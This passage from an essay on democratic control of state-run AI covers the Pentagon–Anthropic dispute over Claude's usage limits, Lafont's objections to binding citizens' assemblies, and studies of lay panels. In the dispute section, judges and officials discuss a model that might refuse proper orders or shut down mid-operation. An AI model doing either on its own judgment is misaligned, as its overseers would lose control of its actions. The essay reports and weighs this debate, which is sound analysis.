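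NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as the succession of people through whom authority passes "to accomplish a lawful objective", and it keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for civil liberties at every level. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes a chain that "runs from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter". A supplier that could switch off a weapon in mid-battle would be an unelected link in that chain, so the rule against outside control follows from this view of authority. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calls the promises about rights "lip service".

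### Anthropic's two limits

By the time Trump signed NSPM-11, the government was already in court with Anthropic, one of its suppliers, over the same principle. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for them were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop it. With those limits in place, the Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work and, in July 2025, gave it an agreement worth up to $200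 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's three million staff. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the same two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

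The Pentagon's reasons appear mainly in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei. Michael argued that Anthropic gained a veto over operations by imposing terms stricter than the law. He said the company's leaders had stated at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond either limit. He also feared that Anthropic might alter or disable the model, and complained that the company had become hostile in the press.

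One incident added to the distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press accounts identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the forbidden purposes. If so, the dispute was more about who had the right to rule out an operation than about any operation the Pentagon had planned.

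On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

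The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, under two laws meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of government systems. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The two sides reached no agreement, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

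### What each court decided

Judge Rita Lin heard the San Francisco case and a three-judge panel heard the Washington one. Their final rulings came a month apart.

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on sabotage of national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
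| What counts as a risk | Covert action by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by anyone, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Advance notice | The government owed it and gave none | Notice afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Designation struck down, with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

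The judges disagreed partly because the laws differ. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that an open refusal in a contract negotiation is neither sabotage nor subversion. The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person". The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition but held that they did not control its case.

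The courts also read the facts differently. Lin noted that the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could access a deployed model and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI system, which left "trust" as its only remaining argument. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage by Anthropic, because Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential and Michael had kept negotiating with it.

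Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority at the appeals court in Washington, looked at future models. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority therefore found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might build its own limits into the next one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas gave weight to the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail.

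Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The word "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside words such as "sabotage", and Henderson read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with federal agencies and contractors but does not oblige anyone to buy Claude, and Lin stressed that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order had breached the separation of powers. Neither court had to decide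 whether an AI system may lawfully carry out mass surveillance or fight without human control, or who should write the limits.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) thinks the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

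### Whether a supplier may set limits

Anthropic's claim to set limits has two parts of unequal strength. One is technical knowledge. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from an understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An aircraft manufacturer that forbids flying above a certain height isn't making defence policy, and a developer that calls its model too unreliable to choose targets is in much the same position. But this claim holds only while the model is unreliable, and the Pentagon could test its reliability independently.

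The limit on surveillance needs a different defence, because a perfectly reliable model would be more dangerous for that purpose. Anthropic based this limit on a judgment about democracy. Amodei wrote that a few uses of AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Hegseth answered that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". His objection is serious because Americans never chose Amodei to say what democracy requires and can't remove him for getting it wrong. Another chief executive might also use the same power to protect a favoured government or block a lawful war.

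Anthropic can reply that it only refused to sell something and did not give an order. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, "makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. A refusal to sell amounts to a veto only when the buyer has no other supplier, and by May 2026 the department had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

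The arrangement Michael described, in which officers would phone the company during an operation, would come closer to a veto. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits. But the easier it is to replace a supplier, the less its limits protect anyone. If Anthropic's competitors accept any lawful use, its refusal to help with mass surveillance does not make Americans safer from it, and they still depend on the law and on the officials who interpret it.

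### Testing the chain of command

Some of the rules for those officials are very easy to change. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had a companion framework that listed forbidden uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" in a single sentence. The list no longer applies, though some of the uses on it may still be illegal under other rules. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the result as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first. The new memorandum has a classified annex and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, as is usual for such documents.

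Defenders can answer that this is democracy working normally. Voters elected a president with different priorities, and the next one can reverse the policy again. If a limit is important enough to outlast a change of government, Congress should put it in a statute. That is a fair answer, but it means nobody can treat a presidential memorandum as a settled statement of society's limits.

Elections also give voters only imprecise control over a particular AI system. Suppose 60 of 100 voters oppose a party's plan for face recognition, but 20 of those 60 prefer the party's tax policy and care more about taxes. The party can win 60 votes by adding those 20 to the 40 who support the plan, and then carry out a policy that most voters oppose. In the United States, the threat of removal is weaker still, because the Constitution bars Trump from being elected to a third term. Voters can still punish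 the president's party, and Congress can cut off funding. These powers give weak control over a setting such as an alert threshold, but an assembly that has dissolved gives voters no control.

Replacing people with machines creates a further difficulty, because the traditional chain of command relies on human beings at every link who have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order. NSPM-11 calls for "steerable" systems, whose internal behaviour their users can shape towards a given set of objectives. An unlawful plan that needs a thousand soldiers needs a thousand people to go along with it, but if software that never refuses does most of their work, the plan needs far fewer. Defenders of the chain of command can reply that a machine making its own assessment of lawfulness might refuse a proper order in battle, which was Katsas's worry. Both risks are real, and reducing one tends to increase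 the other.

A hypothetical case illustrates Amodei's complaint about outdated law. Suppose an agency buys commercial records on 10 million people, which American law often lets it do without a warrant. If an analyst takes an hour to work out one person's movements, contacts and opinions, the job would occupy 5,000 analysts for a year. If an AI model takes a minute, 10,000 copies running at once would finish in under 17 hours. The same law applies in both cases. Most of those people used to have some protection because watching them took too much labor, and no legislator voted to remove that protection.

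The law does catch up, but slowly. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about records collected in 2011, the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history from the phone company. The ruling did not settle whether agencies may buy similar data, as in the example of the 10 million records. Supporters of elected government reply that legislators should fill such a gap by passing a law. They see no reason why a company's or an assembly's guess about what Congress would have wanted should bind the president in the meantime.

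Sometimes, however, the legislature has not acted. The main American policy on autonomous weapons has been a departmental directive since 2012, and the department can rewrite it. Where no statute applies, "any lawful use" can come to mean any use that the executive's lawyers approve. The lack of a vote does not show whether Congress consents. Members have known about the directive for years and could have replaced it, which suggests consent, but their inaction may equally come from deadlock, lack of time or, for secret programmes, failures of oversight.

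Judges are reluctant to fill the gap. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's ruling shows that a court can still stop a punishment it finds unlawful. But a court can act only if it has a case and a legal rule to apply, and a citizen who never learns that software flagged her can't bring a case or find the rule.

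All this gives the legislature a lot of responsibility. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also considers what Congress should do next. Under the accountability argument, Congress could still ask an assembly for advice before writing a law on, say, bulk purchases of location data, because elected members would cast the votes and voters could remove them. Himmelreich's objection about cost would still apply, since the €1.8 million cost of an average assembly could pay for several years of technical staff on the committee drafting the bill.

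## Whether a random sample has authority over everyone else

The two sides disagree about whether an assembly's conclusion is only advice or whether everyone else should accept it because it is the public's own. Supporters argue that a lottery produces a small copy of the country, so the assembly concludes what the whole country would have concluded with the same time and information. Cristina Lafont favours public deliberation but thinks this reasoning fails.

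### Lafont's objection

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, starts from the idea that people govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they must obey. Her argument against giving assemblies the final say then runs as follows:

1. A well-run lottery produces a group whose opinions match the public's on the day it first meets.
2. The members learn and argue, and many change their minds. Otherwise an ordinary poll would do the job.
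3. By the end their opinions no longer match the public's, because the public has not learned what they learned.
4. People who were not there have no particular reason to think they would have joined the majority. The minority heard the same witnesses and reached the opposite conclusion.
5. Asking outsiders to accept the result anyway is asking them for blind deference.

Imagine that 60 per cent of the public opposes live face recognition, and so do 60 of an assembly's 100 members when they arrive. After four weekends, 65 members support it with safeguards. Their judgment may be better than the public's, but most of the country still disagrees with it. If the members then claim to speak for the people, Lafont calls that "usurpation".

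A supporter might answer that the assembly should have power because it judges better. Lafont replies that power should then go to whichever group judges best, and a representative sample of the population is unlikely to be that group on every subject. Organisers might do better with experts, or with a panel that leaves out biased citizens, as courts do when they choose jurors. The supporter's argument would also make it hard to explain why uninformed people should vote in elections.

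In a later article, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) explains that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect the decision to fit their own interests, values and aims. Someone who knows nothing about encryption can follow a civil liberties group she has agreed with for years without deferring blindly. An encryption expert who would accept whatever a majority of strangers decided is deferring blindly.

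The claim that outsiders have *no* reason to expect agreement looks too strong when an assembly's vote is lopsided. If the assembly mirrors the public, a citizen with no idea which side she would have taken has a 52 per cent chance of agreeing with the majority after a 52–48 vote, but a 90 per cent chance after a 90–10 vote, and large majorities are normal. Lafont has conceded something close to this. The political philosopher Robert Goodin described to her a citizen who accepts majority rule because it gives him his way most often, and she agreed that he is not deferring blindly. She added that people care less about how often they win than about what they stand to lose. That matters most to people who already know they are unusual. A man the police have twice stopped by mistake can't assume that 90 strangers with no such experience would share his view of face recognition.

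### Assemblies as trusted advisers

The political scientists Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, defend a smaller role for assemblies. Nobody has time to study every public issue, so citizens have to trust somebody. Parties and lobby groups are well informed, but they use what they know to defend positions they already hold. Assembly members also become well informed, and fewer of them have a position to defend. Voters can therefore use the assembly as an "information proxy" that does some of the studying for them. In an earlier version that Warren developed with Michael MacKenzie, citizens who prefer to spend their time on other issues vote as the assembly recommends.

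Warren and Gastil's first example is from British Columbia, Canada, which in 2004 gave an assembly of 170 people ten months to examine the province's voting system. Over 90 per cent of them backed a replacement, and 57.7 per cent of voters supported it in a referendum in May 2005, just short of the 60 per cent required. Most voters knew little about the new system, but those who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. By a second referendum in 2009, the assembly had faded from memory, and support fell to 39 per cent. Warren and Gastil conclude that trust in the assembly had driven support in the first vote. The fall in support fits their theory, but other things changed in those four years, and people who already liked the proposal may have paid more attention to the assembly.

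Their evidence from Oregon is better because it includes an experiment. The state convenes panels of about 24 voters to examine proposals before a public vote, and prints each panel's one-page statement in the pamphlet it sends to voters. In 2010 one panel spent five days on a measure to impose longer mandatory prison sentences, which had nearly 70 per cent support beforehand, and opposed it by 21 to 3. In an online survey experiment, about two-thirds of voters who had not seen the panel's statement supported the measure, compared with 40 per cent of those who read it. Readers also became less sure how to vote and more inclined to look for more information, so they were not simply obeying the panel. But only 40 per cent of Oregon voters had heard of the panels by the end of that campaign, and the measure passed.

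Lafont approves of advice that helps people judge for themselves. She objects to uninterested citizens copying the panel's vote without looking at its reasons. A proposal with 65 per cent support might then win 80 per cent, which would make its opponents look much more isolated than they are. She wants assemblies to challenge settled majorities or examine new issues on which the public has not yet formed a view. Many questions about state-run AI are new in this sense. Few people have considered how strong a match should be before software flags a face, for example, so an assembly would have little existing opinion to override.

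### Parliaments, courts and a later vote

Citizens already defer to parliaments and courts, so defenders of binding assemblies accuse Lafont of a double standard. She answers that voters choose candidates whose views resemble their own, which gives them at least a weak reason to expect to agree with their decisions. Judges don't represent citizens, but anyone who thinks a law violates her rights can make a court consider the claim. If she loses, she gets written reasons that she can challenge in a later case.

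Assemblies could copy some of this. They can publish their reasons alongside a minority report, and a petition could oblige the government to call a new assembly on the same question. Ancient Athens chose most of its magistrates by lot and made them account for their conduct when their terms ended. Lafont herself accepts some kinds of power for assemblies. She welcomes a proposal under which citizens would start an assembly by petition and parliament would then have to consider the ideas that survived the assembly's scrutiny.

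The comparison with parliaments also supports Lafont less strongly on AI than on taxes. A voter can usually tell where a party stands on taxes, but she would struggle to guess what alert threshold its candidate prefers, and officials she has never heard of will probably choose the threshold anyway.

In a different defence, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge suggests that deference is not blind if citizens authorise a body and can withdraw that authority. Lafont replies that people who could dismiss a dictator at any time would still not be governing themselves while the dictator ruled. This objection is fair against a body with general powers, but less convincing against an assembly that a legislature has asked to settle one narrow question, because legislatures delegate such questions to regulators all the time.

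The simplest reply to Lafont is to give the final vote to someone other than the assembly. The Finnish political scientist Maija Setälä argues for connecting assemblies closely to parliaments, so that elected members have to respond publicly to recommendations. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on a sortition blog, proposes pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one. The elected chamber would publicly scrutinize any bill from the first, so citizens would know about it in advance and could press their representatives to stop it.

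Referendums also leave the final decision to the public, but Lafont points out that if voters have not followed the assembly's work, their uninformed opinions decide the matter and what the assembly learned is wasted. Legislators have staff to read the report, but a vote in parliament returns the decision to the politicians whose motives supporters of the lottery distrust. A referendum on an alert threshold for state-run AI is hard to imagine. More realistically, a minister could write the assembly's recommendation into the operator rules and defend it in parliament. The rule would then rest on the minister's authority, so the assembly would not need any of its own.

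### Who accepts the invitation

Lafont grants, for the sake of argument, that the lottery produces a fully representative sample of the public. In practice, most people who are invited decline, and quotas correct only for the traits that organisers measure.

Trust in the police is one trait that could matter. Suppose half the population trusts the police, and 9 per cent of trusting people accept the invitation but only 3 per cent of distrustful people do. Three-quarters of the volunteers will then trust the police, and quotas for age or region will barely change this unless distrust varies with age or region. Suppose also that, after hearing the evidence, 70 per cent of trusting people and 20 per cent of distrustful people would approve a face-recognition system. The assembly would approve it with 57.5 per cent of the vote, but only 45 per cent of the whole population would approve it after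 hearing the same evidence. Sending more invitations would not help, because the two groups would still respond at different rates.

Organisers can add a quota for trust in the police, as the British organisers did for concern about climate change. To set the quota, they need a reliable estimate of that trust across the whole population, and they have to guess in advance which attitudes will matter. Some people are hard to recruit under any quota. Undocumented migrants, for example, have good reason to worry about police cameras, but equally good reason not to give a government lottery their names and addresses.

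Still, a panel chosen by lot and quota resembles the population more closely than a legislature or a public meeting does, and Lafont accepts this. That resemblance is enough to justify giving the panel an advisory role, but not to support the claim that people outside it should accept its verdict because they would have reached it themselves, at least until somebody has checked what the people who declined to take part would have said.

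### Whether people accept decisions they dislike

Public acceptance does not give a body the right to decide, but supporters of assemblies often promise it, and researchers can measure it. The largest of the recent experiments, reported in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger 2024), surveyed 6,057 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Respondents received a short video and a list of arguments, then chose the assembly they preferred from each of five imaginary pairs. The researchers varied nine features of the assemblies at random to isolate the effect of each.

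Giving an assembly binding powers instead of having it advise officials made respondents 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose it. Including politicians as members made them 5.7 points more likely to choose it. Putting the recommendations to a referendum made no clear difference compared with advice alone. Respondents also preferred large groups, clear majorities and assemblies that had reached the conclusion they wanted. The results were similar in all three countries, even though Ireland has far more experience of assemblies.

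These effects are modest, given that people choosing at random would pick each design half the time. People who distrusted politicians and trusted their fellow citizens, 27.5 per cent of the sample, were more open to binding powers, but Goldberg and colleagues conclude that even this group did not really favour such powers. Between 40 and 50 per cent of respondents in each country had never heard of mini-publics. Respondents were also judging imaginary assemblies on climate and immigration that had no power over them, so their answers are a weak guide to how they would react to a real, binding rule on surveillance.

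Other American evidence is mixed. In survey experiments by Már and Gastil in three states, summarised in the Living Library's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, respondents were on average unsure about mini-publics or inclined to distrust them. People of colour and poorer people trusted them more than others did. In a 2014 survey in Oregon, which already had such panels, 48 per cent of voters rated the panels' judgment as good or very good, compared with 36 per cent for the state legislature and 19 per cent for Congress.

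People seem more willing to accept an outcome they dislike if they think the assembly's members resemble them. A study by Pow, van Dijk and Marien found that respondents who thought an assembly's members were "like them" were more likely to accept its conclusions, even after the researchers controlled for whether respondents agreed with those conclusions. Lafont notes that these respondents wanted members who shared the traits relevant to the issue, not just a general likeness, and that they wanted their opponents included too. An assembly on police cameras, for example, could include both people whom the police have wrongly stopped and victims of crime.

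Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to improve what political scientists call "losers' consent", the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision. They recruited 181 Americans online to vote on three proposals about work, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and told every participant each time that the decision had gone against them. About half the participants had earlier given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system. Separately, about half could explore a map of the people interviewed. An AI model had placed each person on the map by predicting their support for the proposal, and participants could click to hear recordings of these people describing their own experiences.

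The map raised understanding of how the group had decided by 0.77 standard deviations and trust in the decision by 0.71, enough to move an average participant's trust above that of about three-quarters of those who had not seen it. Willingness to comply rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The map did not measurably change support for the policies themselves.

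Being interviewed made people feel more heard but did little to raise their trust. It also weakened the effect of the map, which raised trust by only about 0.18 among interviewees. Fulay and colleagues suspect that interviewees had invested more in the process and so felt more resentful when they lost. If so, consulting people at length before overruling them could backfire.

The researchers fabricated the results so that supporters of a higher minimum wage saw a crowd that opposed it and opponents saw a crowd that supported it. This was a sensible way to study how people respond to losing, but it means the map increased trust in a false outcome. A ministry could use the same tool to win acceptance for a decision it had already made. These participants had at least cast a vote, whereas people outside an assembly don't vote in it.

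### Foreigners and minorities

Even a perfectly random sample can represent the wrong population. Suppose an army must choose between a strict and a loose setting for software that identifies armed men near its checkpoints abroad. The loose setting would save two more soldiers a year but kill ten more villagers. An assembly of citizens from the army's country might include soldiers' parents, but it would include no villagers.

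Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin argued in 2007 that whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which in turn depends on who belongs to the group. To avoid this circularity, he argued, the group has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on important matters is close to the whole world. Since that is impractical, he considered limits on what states may do to outsiders, and compensation for those they harm.

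The opposing view is that a state answers to its citizens. They pay for the army, serve in it, live with the risk of retaliation and can remove the government that commands it. If everyone affected had a vote, enemy soldiers could help decide how the army may target them. On this view, foreigners' protection comes from the law of armed conflict, which binds the army whatever the state's citizens prefer.

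Lafont thinks there is room for both principles. Democracy requires that people who must obey a rule can see themselves as its authors, while justice requires a state to have fair rules for dealing with everyone it cannot avoid affecting. She believes doing both would eventually require some kind of global democracy, which leaves open what a single army should do now. The villagers are also an awkward case for her distinction, because they owe no obedience to the foreign state's laws but can be killed by its soldiers.

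An assembly could hear from such people, or seat a few of them. *What Would Dahl Say?* gives the example of a panel on education policy, which might include adults whose children have already left school, since their experience is useful. An assembly on targeting could include refugees from the region for the same reason. It would probably judge better, but it would no longer be a small copy of the nation. This is not an argument for elected government, since a parliament can ignore the villagers just as easily.

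A lottery gives domestic minorities seats, but only in proportion to their numbers. At the loose setting in the earlier street-camera example, the software wrongly flags about 100 of 100,000 people a day. Suppose 60 of those 100 belong to an ethnic group that makes up 5 per cent of the people scanned. Each member of the group then has a 1 in 83 chance of a false alert, compared with about 1 in 2,400 for everyone else. In an assembly of 100, five members face the higher risk and the other 95 can outvote them. Extra seats would help the group make its case, and a rule that any recommendation also needs a majority within the group would give it a veto. Both remedies depart from the equal treatment that made the lottery attractive.

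Rights offer a different protection. Lafont holds that no majority, in a parliament or an assembly, can settle a question about fundamental rights merely by outnumbering the other side. Someone from the over-flagged group could sue for discrimination, and a court could forbid the loose setting even if all 95 others had voted for it.

But rights don't settle every case. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and reasonable people disagree about what counts as excessive. A proposal by Kyi and colleagues raises a related problem. They would have assemblies drawn from the people affected consent to data collection where asking each person is impossible, as with cameras in public places. But they also say that good consent lets people opt out and change their minds later. A passer-by whom a camera has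 already scanned can do neither, so the assembly's approval is more like a permit than consent. It could justify installing the cameras only if they did not violate the passer-by's rights in the first place.

### What would change minds

Much of Lafont's case is a matter of principle that no survey can refute, but her claim that outsiders have no reason to expect agreement is partly factual. A government could give the same question about face recognition to five assemblies, each with its own lottery and witnesses. If all five reached much the same conclusion by large majorities, outsiders would have a fairly good reason to think they would have done so too. If the assemblies split three to two, none of them could claim to speak for an informed public.

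Supporters should be willing to test the effect of self-selection. Organisers could pay a random sample of the people who declined enough to attend, then compare their conclusions with those of the original volunteers. A large difference would be a strong reason to stop describing assemblies as copies of the public. Researchers could also repeat the Oregon experiment with a statement on police surveillance. They would need to report separately on the groups the police flag most often, because an average rise in support could hide a fall among these groups, who have the most to lose.

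Defenders of elected government assume that voters have some idea what their representatives will do, and this assumption should also be tested. Researchers could ask voters to predict how ministers from their preferred party would set an alert threshold, then ask those ministers to set it. If voters predicted no better than chance, their deference to ministers on such questions would be blind in Lafont's sense, and the main remaining advantage of elected government would be that voters can remove it afterwards.

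## How well ordinary people judge technical questions

Setting an alert threshold requires some understanding of error rates, which most people picked by lottery have never had to think about. An assembly could therefore represent the country perfectly and still misunderstand the system it was judging. Research on lay panels on technical subjects, which began in the 1990s, provides fairly good evidence that members learn and can follow a technical argument, but much weaker evidence that they can correct for a badly framed question or a one-sided briefing.

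### What members learn and how long it lasts

Deliberative polls give some of the clearest measurements, because participants answer the same questions before and after they deliberate. *DeliberationBench* (2026) summarizes findings that participants gain measurable knowledge and that their average opinions often shift substantially. Political opponents can also move closer together on complex policies, though less so on symbolic questions of identity.

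When opinions shift after a discussion, events in the news might be the cause, and a control group helps to rule this out. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, by Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, describes a 2019 experiment called "America in One Room". More than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, and a control group who had not attended answered the same questions.

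The participants became more moderate in the short run but later went back to their old views, according to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website. Some effects lasted longer. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later and reported in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that the groups differed significantly in how they intended to vote. The return to old views matters for a panel on state-run AI because a police force that won the panel's approval could not assume that the same people would still approve a year later. They might have forgotten the evidence or heard better arguments since.

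Learning about a technology can make people less optimistic about it. In 2008, 74 people from six American states spent two weekends in person and nine two-hour sessions online considering technologies for enhancing human abilities. The share who expected the benefits to exceed the risks fell from 82 to 66 per cent, according to policy researcher Richard Sclove's article *Reinventing Technology Assessment* in Issues in Science and Technology. Sclove also describes a 2006 panel in Boston on measuring industrial chemicals in people's bodies. Its members suggested using the data to encourage companies to develop safer chemicals. An environmental health journal later called the idea important and said experts had not proposed it before.

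### Sixteen people and genetically modified crops

Britain held its first national consensus conference, on plant biotechnology, in November 1994. The Science Museum hosted it, and a public research council that funds biotechnology paid for it. More than 400 people answered advertisements in regional newspapers, and a steering committee chose 16 of them. The panel included a road sweeper, an airline pilot and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*.

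Times Higher Education reported at the time that the members prepared over two weekends and wrote seven questions, then debated them with experts for three days in front of the public and the press. The members chose the subjects themselves, and they covered ethics and politics as well as the science, asking how the technology would affect consumers, what moral problems it raised and whether regulation could work.

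The panel members had less control over the witnesses. According to The Independent, the organisers gave them a list of 26 experts willing to appear, and members soon asked for other names. One member said they had not yet met anyone fiercely opposed to plant biotechnology. One lesson the Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* draws is that organisers need to manage public perceptions of the steering committee's independence.

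The panel's final report was informative but rather bland, and it had almost no influence on policy. The Open University attributes the blandness to the consensus rule, since 16 people seldom all agree on anything radical. The report is therefore a poor guide to how well the members reasoned, because their most interesting arguments may have been the ones they could not settle. A panel on surveillance would reveal more about its members' reasoning if it published its votes and the minority's reasons.

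### Two ways to catch an asteroid

Twenty years later, the American space agency NASA asked lay people to consider an engineering decision it had not yet made. It planned to move a rock into orbit around the moon, where astronauts could study it, and its engineers had two designs. Under option A, a spacecraft would enclose a whole asteroid, about 10 metres across, in an inflatable bag. Under option B, it would use robotic arms to lift a boulder of one to three metres off a much larger asteroid.

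In November 2014, Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues ran two one-day forums, with 98 people in Phoenix and 88 in Boston (*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, 2015). The participants read a briefing, watched videos and sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator. They received much the same technical information as NASA's managers, in a shorter form. Option A might bring back more rock, but nobody could be sure beforehand what the asteroid was made of. Option B allowed a better choice of target, but the boulder might not come loose. According to the briefing, each option would cost less than $1.25 billion.

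Option B won 76 per cent of the individual votes, with 91 per cent in Boston and 62 per cent in Phoenix. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) later called the preference "nearly unanimous", which is true only of Boston.

Researchers sat at eight of the 27 tables all day, and their notes are better evidence of competence than the votes. At one Phoenix table, members worried that option A might bring back a loose pile of rubble. They asked NASA's experts, who said that astronauts could still approach the rubble and study it. The members then discussed whether an "engineering challenge" in the briefing meant a serious obstacle, decided that engineers could probably overcome it, and chose option A. At another table, someone said that rubble would be worthless, and nobody objected, although the experts' answer had been on the screen at the front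 of the room. Members of a third table had a tense argument with a woman who had misunderstood them, and the table reached no agreement.

Tomblin and colleagues judged the discussions good overall, with few uncorrected errors. They also noted that two astrophysics students had not dominated their table. They had an interest in a favourable verdict because they were assessing their own event, but they published the poor discussions as well as the good ones.

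The study's measure of learning is much weaker. Before and after the forum, participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "I am aware that there is an international near earth object detection network". On a scale from 1 (full agreement) to 7 (full disagreement), the average moved from 3.14 to 1.73. But anyone who reads that statement learns that the network exists. The rating also depends on people's confidence, which can rise without their understanding more. A short factual quiz, given to participants and a control group, would have measured knowledge directly.

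The framing probably helped option B. The voting sheet asked which design was better "given NASA's Proving Ground strategy", a plan to test technology closer to Earth before using it on a journey to Mars. The briefing presented option B as useful for Mars and as the better choice for protecting the Earth from asteroids, a subject participants had discussed all morning. All 31 people who mentioned Mars in their reasons chose option B, as did 20 of the 21 who mentioned planetary defence. One participant complained that "NASA wants us to select Option B". Tomblin and colleagues concluded that the strategy had not unduly influenced the vote, but a firm test would have needed some tables where participants had not heard about it, and there were none.

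NASA chose option B in 2015. According to *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* in Issues in Science and Technology, the public's votes were not among the formal criteria, but the agency's leaders asked for a summary. The engineers found the participants' reasons more useful than the vote totals. Lindley Johnson, NASA's planetary defence officer, had expected people to pick option B as the logical choice, and thought their support might have been "what pushed it over the threshold".

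The public agreed with many of the engineers, but this doesn't show that it judged well, because people who learn about a problem from engineers are likely to see it as engineers do. The participants also compared the two designs believing that they cost the same. After the deliberation, independent assessments put option B at about $100 million more than option A, according to *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed*, a post on the blog Taming Complexity.

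### Accuracy or an explanation

In February 2019, two British citizens' juries considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that made them less accurate, a question closer to the choices that arise in state-run AI. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) studied the juries in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. One jury met in Manchester and the other in Coventry, each with 18 people and for five days. For each of four uses, jurors chose between three imaginary systems. The table shows their votes.

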